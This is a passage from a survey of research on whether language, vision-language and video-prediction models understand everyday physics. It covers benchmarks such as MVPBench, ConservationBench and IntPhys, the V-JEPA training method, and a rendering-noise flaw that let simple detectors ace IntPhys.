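Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, did this with LLaMA-2, a text-only model from Meta, without any extra training. They gave it series of about a thousand values from systems whose rules they knew. One was the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic behaviour:

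x_{t+1} = r x_t (1 − x_t), with r = 3.9

The researchers added a little noise at each step, so the right prediction was a spread of probable values rather than a single number. They used the model's probability for each successive digit to compare its predicted spread with the true one. The match improved steadily as the series got longer, and the model learned both the average of the next value and how uncertain it was. For many of the systems, the error fell as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the series' length reduced it by about the same proportion.

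But *Context parroting* (2025) shows that a simpler method, copying, can reproduce the power law. The method finds the earlier stretch of the series that looks most like the latest values and repeats whatever followed it. If the latest value of the logistic map is 0.30, and earlier in the series 0.31 led to 0.83, copying predicts 0.83, while the equation (without noise) gives 0.82. A longer series contains closer matches, so the error shrinks. Language models are known to contain circuits that copy repeated patterns from the prompt, so copying is a serious alternative to the idea that LLaMA-2 worked out the rule.

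Either way, the model gets the pattern from the numbers in the prompt, so its success isn't good evidence of what it learned about the physical world from text. A model that only continued the pattern of the glass's heights would put the glass about 0.3 metres below the floor at the next step. To predict that the glass will stop at zero, the model has to know that the numbers describe a glass above a solid floor.

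### Pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, borrowed a task from research on how people imagine machines. A pulley system with a mechanical advantage of 2 lets you lift a weight with half the force, but you have to pull the rope twice as far. The researchers gave four models diagrams of pulley systems, written as drawing code, and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, which ranged from 1 to 5.

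The models gave the exact answer 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five values. Their estimates did rise with the true value, mainly because they rose with the number of pulleys. Counting pulleys is a sensible shortcut, but it fails when some pulleys only change the rope's direction.

A second experiment paired each working system with a jumbled one that had the same number of parts. The models usually picked the working one, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.8. In the third, the parts of the non-working system were properly connected but transferred no force to the weight, and F1 fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give. So the models could partly recognize how the parts were laid out but couldn't reliably trace the force through them. The models tested were GPT-4, its vision version, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all far less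 capable than current systems. At least three had been trained on images, although here they received only code.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) also provides some evidence from inside a language model. It reports that the model's internal activity represents spatial relations in a consistent geometric arrangement that simple linear methods can read. This meets the second standard of evidence, that researchers can find the information inside the system. The work doesn't cover movement or object permanence, so at most it shows that a model could represent a glass as being above the floor, not whether it represents the glass falling.

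### Olympiad physics

Language models are much better at school physics. The International Physics Olympiad is the leading physics competition for pre-university students, and its theory exam has three long problems worth 30 points in total. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) describes a system built around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system generated several solutions to each part of a problem, combined them, and could use Python code to take measurements from figures. It got full marks on the 2025 exam in all five runs, while the best human contestant had scored 29.2.

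Google released that model after the exam, so the problems may have been in its training data. The 2026 exam is a somewhat better test because Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceArena*, gave it to 14 models released before it took place. Six of them scored 29.75. An AI system marked the answers, and the researchers warn that release dates don't prove a model never saw the questions. Still, the result fits a wider pattern. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts re-graded models' answers to written physics questions, concludes that leading benchmarks are close to saturated.

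These results are strong evidence that the models can solve physics problems but weak evidence about their intuitive physics, because a typical exam question about the glass would already identify the relevant object and describe its motion, leaving only the calculation.

Some olympiad problems do require a correct picture of the situation. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 wrote detailed equations for a mechanical system from the 2025 exam but missed a constraint on the total force. The human experts gave it no marks for the two affected parts. A model can therefore write fluent algebra based on a wrong physical picture. The perfect scores since then suggest that newer models make such mistakes less often, at least when the situation is written out for them.

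A language model that solves physics problems with equations could also have intuitive physics, just as a physicist who can calculate the speed of a falling glass also pulls a hand away from the broken pieces. To find out, researchers need questions where the equations don't help and the text doesn't mention the relevant physical constraint.

### Running a simulation

A language model that can write and run code can simulate a glass falling from a counter to the floor and read off the result, instead of predicting it unaided. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) describes an earlier system, Mind's Eye, that answered physics questions better when its prompt included a simulation's result.

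When a language model uses a simulator, the physical rules are those that programmers wrote into the simulator. The model still has to turn the question into a suitable set-up, and errors in the set-up carry through to the answer. For example, in a standard simulator of rigid objects, a glass dropped on tiles will bounce unbroken because nothing in the simulation can shatter. The model has to identify breakage as relevant and add it to the set-up.

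Reading the output is also harder than it sounds. Memery and Subr found that language models reason poorly from the long lists of positions and speeds that a simulator produces. They do better with a list of events, such as "ball rolls over obstacle". So the researchers had a language model write many small programs that detect events, and kept those that scored well on

score = ρ + η − λ − ψ

Here ρ is high if similar simulations get similar event lists, η is high if the program detects something new, and λ and ψ are penalties for long or slow programs. With these event lists, language models were better at summarizing events and answering questions. They could also turn a goal stated in words into a program that scores each outcome, which let an ordinary search method find actions that achieved the goal. Detectors built for one environment, such as a pool table, don't work in a different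 one.

A language model combined with a simulator can predict the results of actions, which is what a world model is for. But a correct prediction is evidence about the combined system, and doesn't show that the language model could have made the prediction alone.

### What about images?

Most leading models are now trained on images as well as text, so their scores can't establish what models learn from text alone. This limitation applies to Gemini's olympiad results and the top scores on *Global PIQA*. The clearest evidence about text alone comes from older models, such as those tested in the original PIQA and EWoK studies and LLaMA-2 in the forecasting work.

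A few recent systems take only text. One of them, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was among the six that scored 29.75 on the 2026 olympiad exam. It received the figures as written descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the descriptions from the exam pages, and people checked them. Huang also cites results for P1, a text-only model that scored 21.2 out of 30 on the 2025 exam, even though it could only guess what the figures showed. A version of P1 with vision scored 21.0.

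Zhao and colleagues tested how much pictures matter by giving 12 olympiad questions that depend on a figure to 12 models that can process images. The models averaged 73% with the original figures, 72% with careful written descriptions and 50% with neither. A good description can therefore replace nearly everything these questions need from a picture, but everyday events usually have no such description. Text under-reports what things look like, and *Event knowledge in large language models* cites studies in which models trained on both images and text overcame this better than text-only models.

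## Can models that take in images and video judge what is physically possible?

Vision-language models can receive images or video of an event, so they depend less on what people write about it. But they receive much less of a video than a person sees, so their wrong answers are even harder to interpret. Researchers have tried several ways to find out whether a model missed an event or misjudged it.

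### How a model receives a video

To give a language model a picture, software cuts the picture into small patches, and an encoder network turns the patches into tokens. These tokens are lists of numbers that the language model processes alongside the tokens for words. If each frame of a video takes up 250 tokens, a minute of ordinary video at 30 frames a second needs 450,000 tokens, while a minute at one frame a second needs only 15,000. Even one frame a second can be too much for a longer video. The videos in *Flat Pack Bench* (2026) last six minutes on average, and for many models the researchers had to use fewer than one frame a second.

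Sampling like this can remove the event that a question is about. Suppose a video shows a marble on a table. At 4.2 seconds a finger enters and flicks the marble out of the picture, and by 4.5 seconds the finger is gone too. A model that gets one frame a second gets the marble at 4 seconds and an empty table at 5. If the video were edited so that the marble vanished at 4.2 seconds without being touched, the model would get the same two frames, so it couldn't work out which version was physically possible, however well it reasoned. If the timing is random, one frame a second will catch a 0.3-second event only 30% of the time.

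Slower events, such as pouring a glass of water, appear in several frames. For a single photograph the problem doesn't arise at all.

### Pairs of nearly identical videos

Models can also get questions right without using the video properly. According to a survey of video models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), many questions can be answered from their wording or from one frame. To detect this, researchers remove the video, keep only one frame, or shuffle the frames, then check whether the score drops.

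Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025), in *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, dealt with the problem by scoring videos in pairs. Their benchmark, MVPBench, has about 55,000 multiple-choice questions. Each video has a near-identical partner with the same question and the opposite answer. For example, one video might show a hand putting a cup on a table and the other a hand picking it up. A model gets credit only if it's right about both, which changes what different ways of answering are worth:

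| Way of answering | Single questions right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to both videos | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss for each video | 50% | 25% |
| Right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes | 80% | 64% |

People answered both questions in a pair correctly 92.9% of the time, while the best open model in 2025 did so 40.2% of the time. A model that answered 63% of single questions correctly and made its mistakes independently would score about the same. The best open model was therefore getting some useful information from the videos, but not much. The videos come from nine sources, including robot recordings and first-person footage as well as intuitive physics tests, so the overall score doesn't measure only physical understanding.

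Models also do badly when videos differ only in timing. *TimeBlind* (February 2026) uses pairs of videos that show the same things but differ in how events unfold. The best of more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got both videos right 48.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for people. The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on what a scene looks like at one moment. Some of the mistakes may occur because models see only a sparse sample of each video's frames, which tends to lose information about timing.

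*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions about real first-person videos of activities such as cooking, rock climbing and basketball. Some questions ask what happened, and others what will happen next or what would have happened if something had been different. Each question has five options and comes in two versions, with the wrong options reworded and the order shuffled. A model has to get both versions right, so guessing would score about 4%. The researchers also removed the 39% of questions that a text-only model could answer in both versions.

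The best model in June 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its extended reasoning switched off. It scored 61.7%, and people scored 84.8%. The gap was much wider for predictions than for descriptions:

| Type of question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing what happened | 76.0% | 64.6% | 90.6% |
| Anticipating what comes next | 45.2% | 37.0% | 83.5% |

These models may have been worse at predicting than describing partly because they received only 10 frames per clip. The clips last 25 seconds on average, so the models saw about one frame every two and a half seconds, and a 0.3-second movement would appear in a frame only about 12% of the time. Missing such movements could hurt anticipation more than description, because the clue to what a climber does next may be a brief shift of weight. Predicting a climber's next move also depends on understanding people's goals,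 so it isn't a clean test of expectations about objects.

The human score is an estimate, because nobody answered both versions of a question. Foss and colleagues also dropped the questions where the most common human answer wasn't the intended one, which raises the human score.

Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* collects newer submissions for MVPBench, CausalVQA and IntPhys 2. Meta's researchers keep the correct answers for the last two private, so they are less likely to end up in a model's training data. Its MVPBench scores come from a smaller set of about 5,000 questions and may differ a little from scores on the full set.

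### Noticing whether an amount has changed

Piaget, whose claims about hidden objects led to the screen experiment, also studied what psychologists call conservation. If you pour water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, the level rises but the amount of water stays the same. Children reliably say the amount is unchanged only from late childhood, so they master conservation later than object permanence.

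Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, tested 112 models with a set of videos called ConservationBench. In 192 of the videos, someone spreads out a row of coins, moves a straw, pours a liquid or reshapes playdough, and the amount stays the same. Each has a matching video in which the amount changes, for instance because some of the water stays in the first glass. The model chooses between "the same" and two kinds of "different", so guessing gets a single question right 33% of the time and both questions in a pair right 11% of the time.

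| | Amount unchanged | Amount changed | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 33.1% |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

All four models in the table date from 2025, and the human scores come from six people who answered a sample of the questions. InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO, a small open model, answers "the same" almost every time. It would have scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro if the test had used only the classic version of the task.

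The last column counts only the cases where a model got both videos right, so a model that guesses has to guess correctly twice. Luo and colleagues compare this column with 33.3%, which is too high a figure for chance, and conclude that only three models did better than chance. GPT-5 was about three times as accurate as guessing. The best model still got both videos right less than half as often as people did.

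The models seem to answer "the same" so often because they learned from text that such amounts usually stay the same. When the researchers replaced the videos with blank white images for 62 of the models and kept the questions, the models said "the same" roughly 70% to 85% of the time. With real videos in which the amount was unchanged, they said so only about 60% of the time. The videos seem to have weakened the assumption that amounts stay the same without giving the models a reliable basis for judging. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for estimates of physical quantities in videos, where models relied more on remembered facts than on the video.

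Showing models too few frames from each video doesn't explain their results on ConservationBench. Increasing the number of frames from 3 to as many as 16 did not reliably improve performance, even for the 15 best models. Frames chosen by people didn't help either, and on the volume and playdough tasks they led to worse results than evenly spaced frames.

A model can still miss something in its frames, such as a little water left at the bottom of a glass. The researchers looked for the cause inside one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When it missed a real change and answered "the same", it gave more weight to the first frame and less to the later ones than when it detected the change. It was also more confident in these wrong answers than in its correct ones. Perhaps the model forms a representation of the starting scene and doesn't update it. This evidence is preliminary and comes from one model,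 and nobody has yet shown that shifting its attention to the later frames would fix the mistakes.

Adding a written description of the video didn't solve the problem. For coins and straws, the models still tended to answer "the same", but for liquids and playdough they switched to answering that the amount had changed, whether or not it had. However, another model wrote the descriptions and may have left out the crucial detail.

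### Seeing or predicting?

In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested seeing and predicting separately by showing models pictures of block towers. They asked about easy visual facts, such as the colour of the background, and then about whether the tower would stay up. Some models interpreted the pictures well but judged the physics less well than people did. Missing video frames can't explain this, because a tower can be judged from a single image. The models were from the GPT-4V generation, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

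Sorting questions by physical principle tells us less about why a model makes a mistake. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly tested video generators, but they also wrote questions about 181 clips for vision-language models. Each model got nine frames and answered a question that was either true-or-false or had up to four options. Guessing would score between 25% and 50%, depending on the mix of question types, and the researchers give no human score for these questions.

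| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 71% | 68% | 87% |
| Object permanence | 43% | 40% | 27% |
| Size and perspective | 55% | 50% | 47% |
| Support | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| All questions | 50.3% | 49.7% | 46.4% |

Upadhyay and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Pro the best model, but Claude Sonnet 4 answered one more question correctly in their tests, 91 to 90. All three models they tested date from 2025. Object permanence was the hardest category for all three, though Claude did equally badly on support. The percentages imply that nearly half of the questions were about object permanence. The researchers suspect that the training data had more examples of ordinary motion than of objects being hidden and reappearing.

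In one hidden-object scene, a ball rolls behind a block and bounces between two walls. The Qwen models scored close to zero on it, while the Gemini models scored over 60%. Guessing would get at least a quarter of the questions right, so the Qwen models must have made the same mistake repeatedly. They could have misread the scene or wrongly predicted where the ball would go, and we can't tell which from a single final answer.

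In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) had models write out four things: the starting state, the change they expect, the resulting state and the answer. A model might write that a cart with a net force to the right will speed up to the left, yet still pick the correct option. So a program checks whether the starting state matches the known facts of the scene, whether the change is physically valid, and whether the answer follows from what the model wrote.

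Seven models took the test in the first half of 2026. Depending on the model, 18% to 42% of correct answers came with an invalid description of the physics. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy, at 76%, and the lowest share of correct answers with invalid descriptions, at 18%. About 62% of all its answers were therefore both correct and physically consistent.

This format also makes it possible to measure the two kinds of failure separately. If a model does better when given the correct starting state, it had been losing points by misreading the picture. If it does better still when given the correct change as well, it had been losing points by predicting badly. The gains, in percentage points, were:

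| Model | Given the correct starting state | Then also given the correct change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +16 | +30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +8 | +20 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | +19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −7 | +1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −9 | −13 |

For the three older or smaller models, prediction was a bigger problem than misreading the picture. GPT-4o lost almost nothing by misreading it. The results for the two newest models are harder to interpret, because giving them correct information mostly made them worse. Bourigault suggests that they had learned to compensate for their misreadings and that the added information disrupted this compensation. Whatever the reason, the method can't locate the mistakes of the strongest models.

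The test is also limited because its scenes are mostly textbook-style diagrams, and some concern circuits or optics, so it is closer to school physics than to everyday expectations. Bourigault doesn't claim that the model used its written description to reach its answer. An inconsistent description is a good reason not to rely on the model's explanation, but the model might have used something better internally.

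How much seeing and predicting each contribute to errors also depends on the model and the subject. *Lost in Perception* (2026) looked at failures caused by misreading an image and measured how often models recovered when given better information about the image. In physics, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered in 61% of cases and LLaMA-4 Maverick in only 7%. In one version of the geometry test, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash never recovered, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B recovered in 63% of cases.

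Developers have released much stronger models since most of these tests, so the scores don't show what the best systems can do now. Some more recent evidence suggests that the general pattern has lasted. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a range of models on real and AI-generated videos. Some questions were about what was visible. Others required the models to reason, for example about what would happen if an icy surface were a cobbled road, or to judge how plausible a video was. The paper found substantial weaknesses in reasoning and in judging plausibility, and a persistent gap between these skills and recognizing what a video shows.

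### Drawing the steps in between

Some models can produce images as well as take them in, so they can draw a prediction instead of describing it. In *Chain-of-Time*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave such models five frames covering two seconds of a scene and asked what it would look like two seconds later. The scenes included bouncing balls, pendulums, pulleys and liquids. The main models were OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, as of December 2025.

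In the direct version of the task, the model drew only the final picture. With the Chain-of-Time method, it drew a picture for every second or half-second, and could use the pictures it had already drawn. This should make the task easier. A ball may hit the floor several times in two seconds, and a model that draws only the final picture has to account for all those bounces at once. A half-second step usually includes at most one bounce.

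The researchers used image-analysis software to find the object in each picture and measured how far it was from its true position. The error generally shrank as the number of steps rose from one to two to four, though in the scenes with the most complicated motion, errors built up slightly from one picture to the next. So the models could predict short stretches of motion better than their direct answers suggested, but had trouble combining them without drawing each stage. Wang and colleagues compare the drawings to the working memory that people use when they imagine how a scene will unfold.

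The intermediate pictures also help show where a prediction went wrong. If the ball is already in the wrong place in the first picture, the model may have misread the frames it was given. If the ball starts in the right place and falls too slowly, the model interpreted the scene correctly but predicted the motion incorrectly.

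## Do video models notice impossible events?

Some video models have larger prediction errors for impossible events than for matching possible ones, but the best-known result is weaker than it first looked. In 2025, Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA, Meta's latent prediction model, picked out the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) then identified a flaw in the IntPhys videos that lets a program that doesn't represent objects score 99.8%. The remaining evidence suggests that V-JEPA models are sensitive to some impossible events, especially objects vanishing or jumping, but there is little evidence that they detect violations of solidity, such as one object passing through another.

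### How V-JEPA works

V-JEPA learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos, so nobody has to label anything. Each training clip lasts about three seconds and has 16 frames. Training goes like this:

1. Software cuts the clip into 1,568 small patches, each 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long.
2. It hides large blocks of the picture for the whole clip. Some of the blocks cover about 70% of the frame.
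3. An encoder network turns the visible patches into summaries, which are lists of numbers.
4. A smaller network, the predictor, uses those summaries to predict the summaries of the hidden patches.
5. Another encoder processes the complete clip and produces the actual summaries of the hidden patches.
6. The training procedure adjusts the predictor and the encoder from step 3 to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual summaries.

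The encoder in step 5 gets no such adjustments. Its settings are a running average of the other encoder's:

θ̄_{t+1} = α θ̄_t + (1 − α) θ_t

Here θ is the settings of the encoder in step 3, and θ̄ is those of the encoder in step 5. α starts at 0.998, so at first each update moves θ̄ only 0.2% of the way towards θ. Keeping the target this steady helps prevent collapse, where every video gets the same summary.

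Predicting summaries lets V-JEPA ignore detail that it can't predict. Suppose a ball rolls past a tree on a windy day. The ball covers less than 1% of the pixels in a frame, and the tree covers half. A model that predicts pixels has to reproduce every leaf, so nearly all of its error comes from the leaves, and predicting the ball correctly reduces that error very little. In V-JEPA, the exact position of each leaf causes errors only if the summaries record it. Training therefore favours summaries that record something like "moving leaves here" and omit the leaves' exact positions. The summaries may also omit the ball's position, so researchers have to test whether they keep it.

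The surprise measure relies on V-JEPA's predictions of future frames, but the model was trained to predict hidden blocks of the picture, not specifically to forecast. Garrido and colleagues tried adding forecasting by also hiding the last quarter of each training clip, but this seemed to lower IntPhys scores slightly. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered IntPhys scores by about 5 points and activity recognition scores by about 20. The researchers concluded that predicting summaries matters more than which parts are hidden.

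### What Garrido and colleagues found

The largest V-JEPA model scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. Guessing would score 50% on each. The pixel predictor VideoMAEv2 and the vision-language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did only slightly better than untrained networks. VideoMAEv2 is built much like V-JEPA but was trained on different videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting summaries rather than pixels.

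The researchers also trained a smaller V-JEPA five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks on each physical principle. It did significantly better on these:

| Principle | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Shape constancy | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
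| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on solidity, collision or colour constancy in GRASP, or on solidity or gravity in InfLevel-lab. Its short memory may explain the InfLevel-lab failures, but not those on GRASP. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate is too low to capture precise contact between objects, or that such contact is rare in the training videos. By contrast, infants from about 2.5 months old seem to expect objects to be solid.

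V-JEPA seemed to need surprisingly little video. The researchers trained it on random samples of HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorials that would take about 15 years to watch. With 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, it scored over 70% on every IntPhys principle. (*Opinion: Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data* extends this work by training V-JEPA on video from children's head cameras.) The type of video also mattered. When trained only on short clips of people handling objects, V-JEPA scored close to chance, though that collection is also much smaller than HowTo100M.

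Garrido and colleagues presented these results as a challenge to the core knowledge hypothesis, since V-JEPA starts with no built-in concept of an object. But for each principle, they had used the number of context frames that gave the best score. They reported that always using two frames made little difference. *Time-JEPA* (2026) also used two frames, with the same frame rate and window length, but found that the original V-JEPA scored only 50.7% on GRASP. The tests may not be equivalent, because V-JEPA comes in several versions and the averages cover slightly different sets of principles. Still, the 66% on GRASP seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

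### The flaw in IntPhys

The IntPhys designers made impossible videos by joining the beginning of one possible video to the end of another. For example, one object goes behind a screen in the first video, and two objects are there when the screen falls in the second. The join happens while the screen hides the objects, so it should be invisible.

People can't see the join between the two source videos, but the background noise changes suddenly there. The rendering software adds faint random noise to each video, about 1 or 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the noise differs between the two. When a screen hides the objects, the change can happen seconds before anything impossible comes into view.

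Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a simple detector to show how much this reveals. It finds the frame where the two videos in a pair first differ, then labels as impossible the one whose still background changes more at that frame. It was right for 99.8% of 6,480 pairs. The researchers also found that their own model's prediction error jumped at the joins and not at the physical events. The team includes Emmanuel Dupoux, who helped create IntPhys and co-wrote the 2025 V-JEPA study.

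The four-video design couldn't prevent this problem, because only the two impossible videos in each set contain a join. Testing untrained networks didn't reveal it either, since they scored near chance. Perhaps a network has to learn to predict video before a slight change in noise affects its errors consistently. But V-JEPA's results on the larger private IntPhys test were a warning sign. It got 0.3% of object permanence pairs wrong, while people got 12.5% wrong. For continuity, the error rates were 0.1% for V-JEPA and 30% for people. A model that does that much better than people on a test of everyday expectations may be using a clue that people can't see.

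Villar-Corrales and colleagues repaired the videos by copying pixels from the possible video into the impossible one wherever the two were almost identical. This made the background noise continuous and left only the physical event different. Scores mostly fell sharply:

| Model | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| AVJ-WM (the researchers' own model) | 99.4% | 70.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, size G | 92.4% | 64.6% |
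| V-JEPA 2, size H | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, size L | 70.3% | 58.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, size g | 64.3% | 64.7% |

With this many pairs, guessing would rarely score more than 1.2 points away from 50%, so every model in the table still does better than chance. V-JEPA 2 in size H got 83% of the repaired continuity pairs right, but only 53% of the repaired pairs about objects changing shape.

The researchers didn't run the original V-JEPA on the repaired videos, so it isn't clear how close its score would be to the earlier 98%. The finding about 128 hours of video is also in doubt, because it came entirely from IntPhys.

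InfLevel-lab offers better evidence because it uses real footage, which has no rendering noise. On its continuity pairs, which Garrido and colleagues counted as object permanence, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 80.6%. The three V-JEPA 2 models scored between 45% and 63%, and the largest scored lowest. On solidity and gravity, every model scored within the range expected from guessing.

### A harder test

IntPhys 2 came out before anyone reported the flaw. Bordes and colleagues created it because they thought the original was too easy and too visually simple. The new test hides objects for longer and covers object permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (the expectation that objects keep properties such as their shape).

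Its 1,416 videos come in three parts. Sixty are for setting up models and 1,012 form the main test. The remaining 344 form a held-out test, whose answers the researchers keep private. For the main test, they report each model's best result from about a dozen runs. They ran each model only once on the held-out test, so those scores are more trustworthy. These were the results in mid-2025:

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out |
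|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30% | 53.75% | 54.65% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22% | 57.51% | 56.40% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.42% | 49.41% | 48.84% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40% | 53.75% | 53.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.39% | 55.63% | 56.10% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.75% | 53.19% |
| People | – | 96.44% | 92.44% |

Bordes and colleagues count Cosmos, a generative model from Nvidia, as a pixel predictor, yet it scored 85% on the original test. This doesn't fit the idea that only latent predictors do well on that test, although the noise in the videos may have helped Cosmos too.

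Whether 56% is better than guessing depends on the number of questions. If a model guesses on n questions, the standard error of its score (the typical distance from 50%) is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

Gemini judged the 344 videos one at a time and got 193 right (56.10%). The standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so its score is 2.3 standard errors above 50%, and guessing would do at least as well a little over 1% of the time. V-JEPA 2 compared the videos in pairs and got 97 of 172 right. Because there are fewer pairs than videos, the standard error is larger, at 3.8 points. Its score is 1.7 standard errors above 50%, and guessing would do at least as well about 5% of the time. The original V-JEPA got 94 pairs right, which guessing would match or beat about 13% of the time.

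These calculations are rough because videos of the same scene aren't fully independent. If all eight models that Bordes and colleagues tested were guessing, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one would do as well as Gemini. So none of the mid-2025 scores is strong evidence that a model did more than guess. The human score is almost 16 standard errors above 50%.

Limited memory is a more likely cause of the low scores than camera movement. Models were also near 50% on videos with a fixed camera, and both V-JEPA models did slightly better when the camera moved. The V-JEPA models in this test handle only 16 frames at a time. At the frame rate of V-JEPA's training clips, 16 frames cover three seconds of a ten-second video, so an object may have disappeared before the model's window begins. Spreading the frames over all ten seconds leaves only 1.6 frames a second, which makes motion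 jerky and hard to predict.

### More recent scores

Later V-JEPA models haven't done better on IntPhys 2. Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested them on the main set's 506 pairs, where random guessing would usually score within 4.3 points of 50%. The V-JEPA 2 models scored 52% to 54%, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 47%, and the researchers' own AVJ-WM scored 49%.

The best vision-language models have become much better. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from a public dashboard run by CAIS. These models judge each video separately, which is harder than choosing between two. Their scores are clearly above chance but still at least 15 points below people's. In 2025, Garrido and colleagues found vision-language models near chance and V-JEPA far ahead, so the order has reversed on this test. One possible reason is that vision-language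 models can reason in words about what was there before an object disappeared, while V-JEPA depends on having predicted the right summary.

A new test by Villar-Corrales and colleagues, IntPhys-X, suggests that this progress is uneven. Every question requires both sight and sound. For example, a model might be given the sound of two drumbeats and have to choose between a silent video with two strikes and one with a different number. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.3% on the basic tasks and the researchers' JEP-AV encoder 65.5%, while people scored between 84% and 99% across all the tasks. Gemini's errors on the test could reflect problems with processing sound or counting as much as problems with physics.

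Prediction error could also be a poor measure of what a video model has learned. An alternative is to train a probe on the model's internal activity, using videos labelled as possible or impossible. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), such probes scored between roughly 55% and 68% on each part of IntPhys 2, for both encoders like V-JEPA and video generators. *GEOPHYS* (2026) reports a much higher score, 93.3%, from combining measures of several models' internal geometry. A stepwise search built the combination by adding whichever model helped most at each step. If the search used the same video pairs as the final score, part of that 93.3% is due to chance.

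### Measuring surprise in a video generator

*LikePhys* (2025) shows how to get a similar measurement from a video generator, which has no predicted summary to compare with the real one. Most video generators learn by removing noise from real videos, so they should make smaller errors on videos that resemble their training videos and larger errors on videos to which they assign a low probability.

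The method takes a possible and an impossible version of the same scene and adds noise to both. The generator then estimates the noise that was added. In a common form, the error for a video x is the average, over many noise levels t and random samples of noise ε, of

‖ ε − ε̂(x_t, t) ‖²

where x_t is the noisy video and ε̂ is the generator's estimate. This average is closely related to the probability that the generator assigns to the video. If the impossible version gets the smaller error, the generator has preferred the wrong one. The overall score, called Plausibility Preference Error, is lower for better models.

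*LikePhys* applies this method to 12 scenarios, including a dropped ball, a pendulum, draped cloth and flowing water. The impossible versions might reverse gravity, let an object sink through the ground or put events in the wrong order. The objects and lighting look the same in both videos of a pair, which helps to separate physics from picture quality. The scores agreed well with people's preferences, and they improved as models got larger and used more computation to generate video. Models still had difficulty with complex and chaotic motion.

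The method doesn't generate new video, so researchers don't have to judge whether a clip looks right. But it has the same weakness as V-JEPA's surprise measure, because anything unusual can raise the error. A generator could probably detect events shown in the wrong order from their jerky motion alone, without having learned how objects behave.

### Physics or unusual motion?

Objects in ordinary videos rarely jump from one place to another. A model that had learned only how patches of colour usually move would therefore make a large prediction error when a ball teleports, and that error would look like an expectation that objects move continuously.

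In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by flipping and reversing videos. They argue that these changes preserve the basic statistics of motion but affect the physics differently. A mirror image of a falling ball is still possible, but if the video is turned upside down, the ball falls up. Playing a video backwards can also make it impossible, for instance when a ball that rolled to a stop starts moving by itself.

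| Change to the video | Still physically possible? | V-JEPA's surprise on GRASP | V-JEPA's surprise on IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right flip | Yes | No increase | Increase |
| Up-down flip | Not if gravity matters | Increase | No increase |
| Played backwards | Not if gravity or momentum matters | Increase | No increase |

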